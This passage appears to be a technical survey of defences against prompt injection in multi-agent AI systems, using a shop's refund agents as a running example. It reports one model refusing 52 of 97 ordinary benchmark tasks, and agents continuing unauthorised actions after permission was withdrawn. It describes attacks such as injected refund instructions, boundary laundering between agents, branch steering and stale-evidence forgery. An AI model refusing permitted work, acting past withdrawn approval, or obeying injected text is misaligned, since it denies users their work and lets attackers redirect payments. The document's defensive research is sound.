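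This works well for the Reader, because the customer's email reaches it as tool output, the lowest rank. It works badly for the Payments agent, because the Coordinator passes on the $900 in a message with the role "user", a higher rank that the Payments agent's model has been trained to obey. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this training makes a wrong label dangerous, because it gives any text under a privileged label more influence. More ranks might help, with the manager above the Coordinator and the customer at the bottom. But *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes five levels, found no earlier published method for training more than three or four.

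Spotlighting marks the outside text itself. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three versions at Microsoft in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so the email might read "Please^refund^my^order". Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which only strong models read reliably. In each case, the developer instructs the model never to obey the marked text.

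On 1,000 documents with planted instructions, datamarking cut the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from about 50 percent to about 3 percent, and encoding cut it to zero when the task was to summarise. However, the planted instructions were simple and only asked the model to answer with a particular keyword. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of datamarking that inserts a mark into emails every eight characters. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases, so part of the benefit may come from garbling the attack rather than helping the model tell who wrote the text.

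In the shop, the marks would also disappear when the Reader writes its summary. The shop could mark every summary again before the Coordinator reads it. It can't mark the Coordinator's orders, because the Payments agent has to obey them.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is a poor test of these defences, because a real attacker can see what failed and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. In their search method, a program proposes injections, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to write the next batch.

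| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Separate programs that scan text for injections did little better. The search attack beat three of the four scanners more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent. Human attackers also succeeded, with 265 working attacks on spotlighting alone. They often presented the harmful action as a step that had to come before the user's task. For example, the shop's customer could write that company policy requires a test payment to the new account before any refund.

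Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and many attempts. An attacker who emails a shop as a customer gets much less feedback, though anyone can practise on the same public model first.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so contestants were still finding attacks that worked at the end. They could read the whole conversation before writing their injection, which real attackers usually can't.

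*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, less than 1 percent of the attacks carried over from that competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that attack models trained with earlier methods found no successful injections against frontier models.

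Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker that runs teams of agents, which test injections, share notes and see one another's best attempts. It reliably tricked models that had looked robust in public tests, and the models' resistance fell as the attacker became more capable. A near-zero attack success rate can therefore simply mean that the attackers in the test were weak.

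In this test, the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the task, such as logging someone's health readings while the agent booked a tutor. Detecting dangerous actions therefore couldn't stop the attack. The shop has the same problem, because a refund order looks harmless too. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models, so their results apply only to the models themselves.

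Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give a more basic reason not to leave the decision to the model. The model could receive exactly the same text in two sessions, one where the manager wrote the line about the second email address and one where the customer did. A model that applies a fixed rule to the text alone must give the same answer both times, so it either obeys the customer or refuses the manager. A label in the prompt would show who wrote the line, but the model would still decide how much weight to give the label, and many of Nasr and colleagues' attacks worked by imitating a privileged source.

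### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to take that decision away from the model. It builds on Willison's idea of using one model to plan and another to read. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues describe it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL divides an agent into three parts:

- The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program that sets out the steps. It never sees what the tools return.
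- The quarantined model reads untrusted content and answers questions about it. It has no tools.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It records which sources each value came from and checks the shop's policy before every tool call.

If a single CaMeL agent handled the refund, its program might look like this:

```
email  = read_email(order 81)
wish   = quarantined_model("refund, replacement or other?", email)
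record = look_up_order(81)
if wish is "refund":
    pay(record.account, record.amount_due)
    send_mail(record.address, "Your refund is on its way.")
```

The planning model finishes this program before anything opens the email. The hidden line can influence the value called "wish", but it can't add a step that pays $900. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that an agent can follow only the paths in its plan.

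Suppose the planning model had mistakenly written a step that used the quarantined model to extract the amount the customer wants, and had passed that amount to the payment step. The $900 would then reach the payment step, but the interpreter would have recorded that it came from the email, and the shop's policy could refuse any amount or account from that source. The policy has to list the exact fields to accept, because a policy that accepted anything from the order database would also accept a delivery note the customer had typed.

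*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can get lost when models paraphrase and combine their inputs. CaMeL's interpreter avoids this by labelling the quarantined model's answer according to the inputs used to produce it, regardless of the answer's content. The Reader's polite summary of the $900 request would therefore still count as the customer's text.

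The interpreter also has gaps. It runs a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of the language, such as error handling, make it hard to guarantee where information goes. Garby and colleagues found another weakness, which Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a plan sets "voucher" to no and changes it to yes only if the customer's email sounds angry. If the email is calm, "voucher" may keep its trusted label, even though the customer's words decided its value.

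*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while agents completed a comparable share of their tasks. The tests covered only single agents.

### Boundary laundering

The shop could simply run CaMeL inside each of its five agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this idea on a system with three agents: an Orchestrator, a SQL agent that could query a database, and a Notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. GPT-5.2 served as both the planning model and the quarantined model in every agent. The user asked for a summary of the job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. In the database, an instruction asked for the applicants' data to go to an outside email address as well. The attack then worked as follows:

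1. The Orchestrator's planning model wrote a program that would ask the SQL agent for the data, have the quarantined model summarise it, and insert the summary into a request to the Notification agent.
2. The SQL agent's planning model wrote a program with a single database query. The planted instruction came back as data, so neither planning model saw it. Both programs were the same as they would have been without an attack.
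3. The Orchestrator's interpreter inserted the summary, with the planted instruction, into the request to the Notification agent.
4. The Notification agent treated the whole request as its user's words. Its planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program with two steps, the Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction when it reaches the next agent. The data leaked even though all three agents kept to their own plans. The same thing would happen in the shop if the Coordinator's program put the Reader's summary into the sentence "Settle this request", because the Payments agent's planning model would treat the $900 as part of the Coordinator's instruction.

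Running CaMeL in each agent stops attacks that need to take over the agent reading the planted text, such as OMNI-LEAK. When Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated that attack against agents that each ran CaMeL, it failed in all five trials. Five trials are too few to estimate the attack's success rate precisely, but the result makes sense because the SQL agent's planning model never received the planted instruction.

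### Why secure agents can form an insecure system

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general result about systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent calls the agents below it as if they were tools, as the shop's Coordinator does. Any such system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even when every agent has it individually.

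The proof assumes that the agents are reasonably flexible. For any tool an agent has, some request must lead it to use the tool and return the result. For any two tools, some request must lead it to use one and then pass the other an input that depends on the result. Other agents count as tools here, and the two tools may be the same one.

An agent such as the Reader, which has a tool with untrusted output, must have another agent above or below it in any tree of two or more agents. If there is one below, some request will make the Reader open the email and then give the lower agent an instruction that depends on the email. If there is one above, as in the shop, the Coordinator can ask the Reader for the email's contents and then call the Reader again with an instruction based on the answer. The Reader's planning model then receives the customer's words as a request from the Coordinator.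 In both cases, untrusted data has shaped an agent's plan.

So even a system with only a Coordinator and a Reader can fail in this way. However, the proof shows only that some request will open the gap, and many requests may not. It also depends mainly on the second assumption, which allows agents to build instructions out of what they have read. The proof would not apply to a system whose agents couldn't do this.

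### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL, which Peters-Gill and colleagues propose as the remedy, takes that ability away. It divides every call between agents into a message, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of named variables, whose contents that model can't see. The Coordinator's order would become:

```
payments_agent(
    message   = "Refund order 81. Use the amount and account supplied.",
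    variables = {"amount":  record.amount_due,
                 "account": record.account})
```

The Payments agent's planning model reads the message and writes a program that fetches the two values by name when it runs. If someone planted a sentence in the account field, the planning model would never read it, and the payment tool would receive an invalid account.

The interpreter enforces two rules. A message may not depend on the output of any tool, and every variable keeps its record of origin when it passes to another agent. The first rule restores control-flow integrity to the whole system, because the manager's request determines the Coordinator's plan, that plan contains every message the Coordinator might send, and those messages determine the plans of the agents below. The second rule lets a policy at the payment tool recognise that a number came from the customer's email, even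 after it has passed through the Reader and the Coordinator.

This makes some ordinary instructions awkward. The Coordinator can't tell the Mailer that the customer is upset about a broken lamp and deserves an apology, because that information came from the email. Instead, the Coordinator has to send the Reader's summary as a variable and ask the Mailer to write a suitable reply. The Mailer's quarantined model can then use the summary to write the reply, but it can't send anything itself.

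The guarantee also applies only to agents arranged in a tree. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave peer-to-peer messaging and shared storage to future research. If the agents run on different machines, the record of origin has to travel with the data. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) suggests labelling content with its verified sender and keeping the label attached when an agent stores or combines the content, although stored memory can easily lose such labels. A signature could protect the label in transit, but not from a hijacked sender.

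### MultiAgentDojo

To measure the difference, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo, a test for systems of several agents. Each of its four groups of tasks has an orchestrator in charge and two to four specialist agents who divide the tools among them. In the banking group, for example, one agent handles payments, another reads files and a third manages the account. Combining the ordinary tasks with the attackers' goals gave 949 attacked tasks, which the team ran with five models under three settings. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

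| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

When CaMeL ran in each agent, every attack that got past it was a case of boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites. The orchestrator copied a website's text, including an injection, into its instructions for the Slack agent, which then sent a malicious link to someone else.

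The gap between 0.2 and 0.0 percent is small, about five attacks out of 949 even for GPT-4.1, but it may understate the need for a new protocol because the injections came from a test for single agents. An attacker who knew how the shop's agents were connected could write text meant to still work after being passed from one agent to the next. The three-agent demonstration is better evidence of what such an attacker could do. The case for multi-CaMeL also depends more on the design of its two channels than on its score, since zero successes in 949 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4 percent, by Peters-Gill and colleagues' estimate.

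GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show the model is immune, because the result may reflect the particular attacks tested, and at least one attack succeeded against every model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. A model can also have a low attack success rate for reasons unrelated to security. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28 percent of the ordinary tasks without an attack, so it may have failed many of the attackers' tasks because it could not carry them out. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the test with prompt injection.

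### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues used AssetOpsBench to measure the effect on useful work. In this benchmark, an orchestrator and four specialists answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which sensors on a cooling unit could reveal an overheating compressor. They excluded 29 tasks that needed missing data, leaving 112. The table shows the change in the share of tasks completed, in percentage points.

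| Change | Average of five models | Average of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From no CaMeL to CaMeL in each agent | −21.6 | −13.4 |
| From CaMeL in each agent to multi-CaMeL | −3.2 | −0.85 |

Most of the loss therefore comes from CaMeL itself. The separate channels add little, and their extra loss was within the margin of error for each model. But the total loss is about 25 points on average and 14 for the two strongest models, which is a lot for a company that depends on its agents. The shop would probably lose less, because it handles the same few kinds of refund every day and could test its plans in advance.

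Many failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the Records agent reports that order 81 went out in two parcels, an ordinary Coordinator can decide to look up the second one, but a CaMeL Coordinator can look it up only if its plan already has a branch for a second parcel. The planning model also needs a description of exactly what each tool returns, since it can't see the results, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both tests.

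In other failures, a specialist couldn't find the data for the right machine or dates, so it returned similar data, and the orchestrator's program continued without detecting the substitution. A Records agent that couldn't find order 81 might return the same customer's order 18, and the shop would refund the wrong amount. The plan needs a line that compares the requested order number with the returned one.

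### Choosing branches and supplying false values

Even with multi-CaMeL, the customer's email has some influence over the refund. It determines whether "wish" becomes "refund" or "replacement", and so which branch of the plan runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call the malicious use of this influence "branch steering". They demonstrated it on agents that operate a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking. The plans included a routine step to close any cookie notice, so an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site.

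Foerster and colleagues tried two defences. Checking the page's underlying code caught some fake notices but missed others. A second model, asked to confirm each click, couldn't separate fake notices from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks. They also could not write a simple policy against the attack, because a click at given coordinates might do anything.

The shop is better off because its payment tool takes an account and an amount, and a policy can restrict where each comes from. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without such a policy, so they measured only whether an attacker could change the plan. The shop needs one because the Coordinator's plan might take the amount from the email and pass it on as a variable. Without a policy, multi-CaMeL would then keep the customer's sentence away from the Payments agent's planning model but still pay the $900.

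Policies on values don't control which branch of a plan runs, so somebody at the shop should read each plan as if the customer could choose every branch that depends on the email. A choice between a refund and a replacement is harmless if the manager has approved both. But if a plan skips the check for returned goods when the customer claims to have posted them, a customer can avoid the check by lying.

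### When the instructions are in the data

The planning model can't turn some requests into a fixed plan because the steps are in a document it isn't allowed to read. For example, the manager might ask the agents to follow the steps in a courier's claim form. Reading the form would let whoever wrote it control the agents, but without reading it, the planning model has to guess the steps.

A related system, Fides, calls its planning model again after every step but hides untrusted results from it. The plan can therefore develop as the work proceeds, but the planning model still can't read the form. In Foerster and colleagues' browser and desktop tests, Fides and CaMeL completed similar shares of tasks, but Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

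Conflux, by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, allows an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to take that action. For example, agents may follow steps that a manager wrote in a document, but not if a customer can also edit that document. *SafeFlow* (2026) also tracks untrusted content across messages and delegated tasks, and delays risky actions until it has checked the whole path from source to action.

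Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule in Conflux prevents such misuse of authority if the record of influence is complete. Their AgentDojo runs only involve reading data, so they don't show how the system performs when agents take real actions.

The rule also has the same drawback as David C's rule for lowering a model's privileges. Once the Reader's summary has influenced the Coordinator, Conflux would refuse the $120 order too. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest scheduling the work so that an agent acts before it reads. This suits the refund because the manager has already approved it and the order database supplies the amount and the account. The Coordinator can have the Payments agent send the $120 first and ask the Reader about the email afterwards, when only the Mailer's reply depends on it.

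## Checking claims and authority at the tool

Allow-lists, signatures and budgets don't stop the Coordinator from making a false claim. Suppose a customer falsely writes that the manager has already agreed to a $200 goodwill payment on order 81, and the Coordinator repeats this to the Payments agent as a fact. The message still passes all of those checks.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure. A user asks only for a summary of invoices, but text in one message leads a finance agent with a valid credential to make a payment.

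A tool that required a narrowed token would refuse such a payment, but the shop has to set up the tool to require one. A token also covers only permission, so it doesn't show whether other claims are true, such as a claim that the customer has returned the goods.

### The tool gate

The gate in front of the payment tool is the last point where the shop can refuse a payment. It compares each detail of the proposed payment with rules and records that the agents can't change, and refuses the payment if any check fails or can't finish. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies three requirements from older computer security to such a gate. Every request must pass through it (complete mediation). The agents must not be able to tamper with it, so it runs as a separate program. Its rules must be predictable enough for people to analyse and test.

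Popular software for building agents doesn't provide this gate by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe, and found that their default settings leave the decision to the developer. In its demonstration, an unauthorised payout went through in a simulated payment system, and a gate then refused the identical call. The gate also refused a payment whose amount was NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". A rule that refuses amounts above $200 would let NaN through, because computers treat it as neither above nor below any number. A rule that accepts only amounts of $200 or less is safer.

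Complete mediation is hard to achieve. *Governed MCP* (2026) first reported that all 123 paths from agents to the system passed through a check, but withdrew the claim after a later count found 59 paths, 43 of them checked. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a gate on tool calls checks only the actions an agent declares. If the Payments agent could run its own code and knew the bank's password, it could pay someone without calling the payment tool, so only the gate should hold that password.

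The gate also needs a record of what the user asked for, because a value can come from a trusted source and still be wrong. For example, the Coordinator might take another customer's account from the order database. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested 50 attacks that used unauthorised values from trusted sources. A gate that checked only where values came from let all 50 through. The paper's own gate, which also compared each value with a record of the user's request, blocked them all. A check modelled on CaMeL also blocked all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks.

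Even a gate that works perfectly depends on its rules and its data. It can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote, and if a compromised directory supplies the wrong address, the gate will approve that address (*Agenra*, 2026).

### Sending, approving and acting

Zhu and colleagues, who separate the right to send messages from the rights to approve and to act, describe each with its own structure.

- The communication graph shows who can send messages to whom, like the shop's allow-list.
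- The authorization hypergraph lists the groups of signers who can approve each action together. (An ordinary graph links points in pairs, while a hypergraph can link any number.) For the refund, the only group might be the manager alone.
- The execution graph shows who can ask a tool to act, and whether the tool checks for approval first. In the shop, only the Payments agent can request a payment, and the gate checks every request.

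The Coordinator can carry the manager's approval to the Payments agent without being able to approve anything itself. What it carries is a proof, a set of signed statements about one particular action. The gate applies this rule:

```
accept the action only if:
    the signed statements match this claim, action, order, version and scope
    and the proof is within its time limit
    and the valid signers include every member of at least one approved group
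```

Suppose S is the set of people or services whose signatures are valid. The last condition requires S to include every member of at least one approved group Q (Q ⊆ S). Two signatures from the same signer count as one. The gate checks the signatures itself and ignores any text that describes them.

#### The authority cut

The authority cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to produce a valid proof of a false claim. It equals the size of the smallest approved group:

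authority cut = min |Q|

| Rule for approving a refund | Authority cut |
|---|---|
| The manager signs | 1 |
| The manager and the accountant both sign | 2 |
| Any two of three managers sign | 2 |
| Any two of three managers sign, or the owner signs alone | 1 |

An attacker who controls the owner's key can satisfy the last rule alone, even though that rule looks stricter than the first. An emergency override can therefore undo the protection of a two-person rule. Of the two rules with a cut of 2, requiring any two of three managers is more practical because one of them can be on holiday.

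The cut is reliable only if each signer controls a separate key and honest signers never endorse an unsupported claim. If the shop stored two managers' keys in one signing service, an attacker who took over that service would have both. Agents make poor signers for a similar reason. If the Coordinator and the Records agent both had to sign, but both relied on the Reader's summary, one email could mislead them both, even though the cut would nominally be 2.

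### What the models requested and what the gate allowed

Zhu and colleagues tested four models on artificial tasks, such as paying an expense claim. Each task had a true version and a false one, but the model saw the same claim in both, so it couldn't tell them apart.

One experiment gave each model 240 cases in which the claim was false and its proof invalid. GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in none, but Nemotron 3 Super did so in 52.1 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2 percent. The gate blocked every request, but it is designed to reject invalid proofs, so this result only confirms that it worked. The request rates are more informative because they show how much damage Nemotron and Llama could have done without the gate.

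The gate refused 257 requests in this experiment. The researchers then showed the model the facts and let it choose again, and all 257 times it chose a safe step, such as asking for confirmation. A refusal should therefore include the facts, as long as they come from the shop's own records.

The models were better at noticing problems they could read, such as an old date, than invalid signatures, which they can't detect from the text. Among ten kinds of faulty proof, only a reused old proof made at least three models much more cautious. It reduced requests by 73.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude and 33.3 for Nemotron, but only 3.3 for Llama.

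#### Labels about the source

A separate experiment with three of the models changed only the information about who had made the claim. The table shows how often each model chose the protected action when the claim was false.

| Information with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Wording that claims authority | 0.0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
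| Verified identity of the source | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope source | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Details unrelated to authority | 0.0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

The results for true claims were within seven percentage points of these. The labels therefore changed how willing a model was to act, but didn't help it tell true claims from false ones. Nemotron stopped acting altogether when it saw a verified identity, and acted most often when it saw irrelevant details. A shop that switched models could get the opposite reaction to the same label.

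#### Routes and signers

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a message's route matters by sending identical final messages by different routes, in 12,480 calls to the four models. None of their 27 comparisons showed a large effect, which they defined as a change of at least 10 points that chance was unlikely to explain. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the route sometimes mattered a lot. In one setting, switching between two routes cut false payments by 33 points with GPT-5.4 and 17 with Claude, raised them by 7 with Llama and made no difference with Nemotron. The routes differed in more than length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of extra hops.

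The direct test of the authority cut used only Llama. No false payments went through when there were fewer compromised signers than the cut, and all of them did once the number reached the cut. The team had excluded Claude and Nemotron because they failed behaviour checks in a pilot, which may have removed models for being cautious. Caution can also keep a model from acting on true claims. In an earlier experiment with a two-of-three rule, Claude took the protected action in only 0.8 percent of the cases where the claim was true. A gate can't fix this because it can only block payments that a model tries to send.

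An attempt to test messages, approvals and tools together produced no usable results because the agents that forwarded messages didn't follow the required format. All the tasks were synthetic, so the percentages don't show how often real systems fail.

### Proof-Carrying Messages

In Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), the service that signs the agents' messages also produces the proof that a gate requires. In his main example, which is close to the shop's refund, a person called Alice approves refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour, and an agent asks for $120.

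The signing service also keeps a log that the agents can't write to. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains why this separation matters. If the Coordinator kept the only record of the manager's approval, that record could look exactly the same whether or not she had given it. With PCM, the refund would work like this:

1. The Coordinator's program submits each tool call to the signing service, which records the call and decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person.
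2. If a person has to decide, the service records the question and the authenticated answer.
3. For important calls, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result, so the log doesn't depend on the Coordinator's account.
4. The Coordinator writes its order and attaches the records that support each claim. The service signs the whole message.
5. The Payments agent's side checks the message and its records against public keys that it already has. It doesn't need to contact the service.

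The Payments agent receives only a few records, so it needs a way to confirm that they belong to the log. The service hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which it signs. This structure is called a Merkle tree. In a log of eight records, the Coordinator can show that record 3 belongs by supplying three other hashes:

```
a   = hash(hash of record 3, hash of record 4)
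b   = hash(hash for records 1-2, a)
top = hash(b, hash for records 5-8)
```

If "top" matches the signed hash, record 3 is in the log and nobody has altered it. The number of extra hashes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, rounded up, so a log of a million records needs 20.

#### Proven, unproven and failed

PCM gives each claim one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
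|---|---|---|
| Proven | A record from someone other than the agent supports the claim | The log contains the manager's approval of this refund |
| Unproven | The evidence is missing, inconclusive or only the agent's own report | The Coordinator mentions an approval but attaches no records |
| Failed | The evidence is invalid or doesn't support the claim | The attached approval is for another order |

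The receiver must reject a message if any claim in it fails a check. If no claim fails but at least one is unproven, the receiver may treat the message as an unverified statement from the sender. This lets an honest agent mention something it can't prove, but a payment should require proof of every claim.

PCM currently supports four kinds of claim: that a software test passed, that a person approved something, that an agent reached a certain internet host, and that an agent wrote a certain file. The shop can't use PCM to prove that the customer returned the goods. The shop could prove that an agent connected to the courier's website, but not what the website reported.

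#### Matching an approval to a payment

A genuine approval can still mislead. Agents choose the names of their own calls, so a steered Coordinator could ask to read a file, name that call "refund-81-approved" and get a person to approve it. An early draft of PCM would then have accepted a claim that the person had approved "refund-81-approved". The current version requires three linked records: the call, the question to the person and the answer. The receiver can also check that the approval covers the present request. Ghosh added this check after a receiver in his tests accepted an approval for a $5 refund as support for a $50 one.

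PCM carries permission in a chain of signed grants. Each chain must start with the exact terms a person approved, and it can last at most 24 hours. As with macaroons, each later grant can only narrow the one before, but agents can't issue grants on their own. The signing service checks each new grant, and the receiver checks the whole chain again.

These checks run when the Payments agent receives the message. The shop should repeat them at the payment tool. Otherwise the Payments agent could accept a valid order for $120 and then call the tool with $900.

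The same key signs every agent's messages, the grants and the log, so anyone who steals it could forge both the order and the manager's approval. Outside witnesses can countersign the log to expose changes to past entries, but their signatures don't cover messages or grants.

### Testing PCM on false messages

Ghosh's larger test of PCM used 926 messages from real program runs, including the 712 false messages that showed the limits of signatures. He also modelled what a receiver could check under six deployed protocols. Some check who sent a message. SCITT, a standard for logs of signed statements, checks that a record is in a trusted log. AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent check signed permission for purchases.

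| Protocol | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with signed agent cards | 712 |
| uAgents | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | 682 |
| SCITT | 550 |
| Verifiable Intent | 509 |
| AP2 | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

PCM rejected 626 of the false messages and marked 76 as unproven. The combination of three protocols did badly because none of them links a claim to a record that supports it, so a sender could attach a true record to an unrelated false claim.

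The totals depend on which kinds of false message a test includes. Of the 712 false messages, 450 were about tests, hosts or files, which the two purchase protocols were not designed to check. AP2 caught 132 of the 153 false approvals, the kind that matters most to the shop. However, Ghosh attributes up to 63 of AP2's rejections to information missing from his test data.

PCM missed two of the four goals he had set before the first run. It accepted some lies when the goal was to accept none, and it proved 76 of 78 honest claims (97.4 percent) when the goal was 99 percent. Both misses involved a website that returned a "page not found" error. The agent had reached the site, but the log recorded the call as a failure.

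A message with one claim is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. The two programs take 0.8 and 1.2 milliseconds to check a typical message. The sender may also have to wait about a second for the log to sign its latest records, but neither the added size nor the delays would matter much for a refund.

The more serious doubt is that Ghosh tested his own protocol with his own benchmark. He ran everything on one computer and used the test to improve PCM. The first version accepted 23 of 687 false messages, and he fixed several faults before the final run on a slightly larger set. Nobody else appears to have published a test of PCM. An attacker who studied the finished protocol might find false messages that don't fit his 16 categories.

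### Stale evidence

All ten false messages that PCM accepted relied on stale evidence, a genuine record that a later event had made out of date. In five, the sender cited a software test's earlier pass, though the test had since failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, an agent had written a file twice and cited the first version. Something similar could happen in the shop if the Records agent wrote a file showing $120 due, corrected it to $60 and then cited the original.

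PCM accepts these messages because its claims are about whether an event happened, and the sender chooses which records to show. Ghosh suggests that receivers reject evidence older than a set limit, or older than the last change they know of. A receiver that has the file can also compare its contents with the claim. In a later version, he plans to make senders include every record from the original event to the moment of signing, which would add about one kilobyte per record. This would reveal a later failure in the same session, but not one in another session.

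A small experiment by a different group supports checking the age of evidence. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave checkers readings taken before a network fault as if they were current. A checker that looked only at the content accepted the readings in all nine cases, while checkers that also verified the readings' origin and age accepted none. The nine cases were repeats of only three tasks, and the experiment didn't involve PCM.

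### The refund under both systems

The shop would get the same results whether it paid only when the manager's approval passed Zhu and colleagues' rule or only when PCM fully accepted the message.

| What happens | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Coordinator claims an approval that nobody gave | Refused | It has no valid proof |
| The manager approves up to $200 on order 81, and the order is for $120 | Paid | The approval covers it |
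| With the same approval, the order is for $900 | Refused | The amount is over the limit |
| With the same approval, the order is for $200 | Paid | Neither system knows that the shop owes only $120 |
| The customer's email persuades the manager to approve $900 | Paid | The approval is genuine |
| The manager approves the $120, then withdraws her approval | Paid | The proof is still within its time limit |

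As with tokens, the shop still has to check the amount due and the recorded account. Requiring two managers might help when the customer's email misleads one of them, as long as the second checks the order instead of reading the same email.

### When the manager withdraws her approval

If the manager withdraws her one-hour approval because of a fraud warning, both systems will keep accepting it until the hour is up. Zhu and colleagues' rule checks how old the proof is but not whether the approval still stands. PCM has no way to withdraw a grant, and the planned change to its evidence covers tests and files but not approvals.

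The payment tool could look up the approval just before it pays, but even this can leave a gap. If the tool checks at 10:09:59 and sends the money two seconds later, the manager can withdraw in between. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes combining the check and the action in one indivisible step:

```
in one indivisible step:
    refuse unless the approval is still in force
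    refuse unless it covers this exact order, amount and account
    refuse unless the facts it relied on are unchanged
    mark the approval as used and commit the payment
```

If approvals and payments are on separate systems, the approval system can issue a single-use reservation that expires quickly. The payment system then uses up the reservation as it commits the payment.

A single approval must meet all the conditions. Suppose the manager approves a $120 refund for two lamps, and the customer then keeps one. A second manager approves the changed order but later withdraws that approval. If the gate checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches the current order, the first approval passes one check and the second passes the other, although no valid approval covers the current order.

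Such mistakes occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security notices for three agent products, describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the software did something that the approval hadn't covered, and in the other 5, an approval remained valid after a change that should have cancelled it. He also tested agents that fixed software bugs and published the result. Someone withdrew permission to publish before the agents had finished. A service that checked only whether the software and its destination had changed still published all 12 releases, while a service with the combined check published none. The combined check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

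Telling the agents about the withdrawal also helps, but less reliably. In another of his tests, a prompt notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five models mostly carried on, even when they could have looked up the change.

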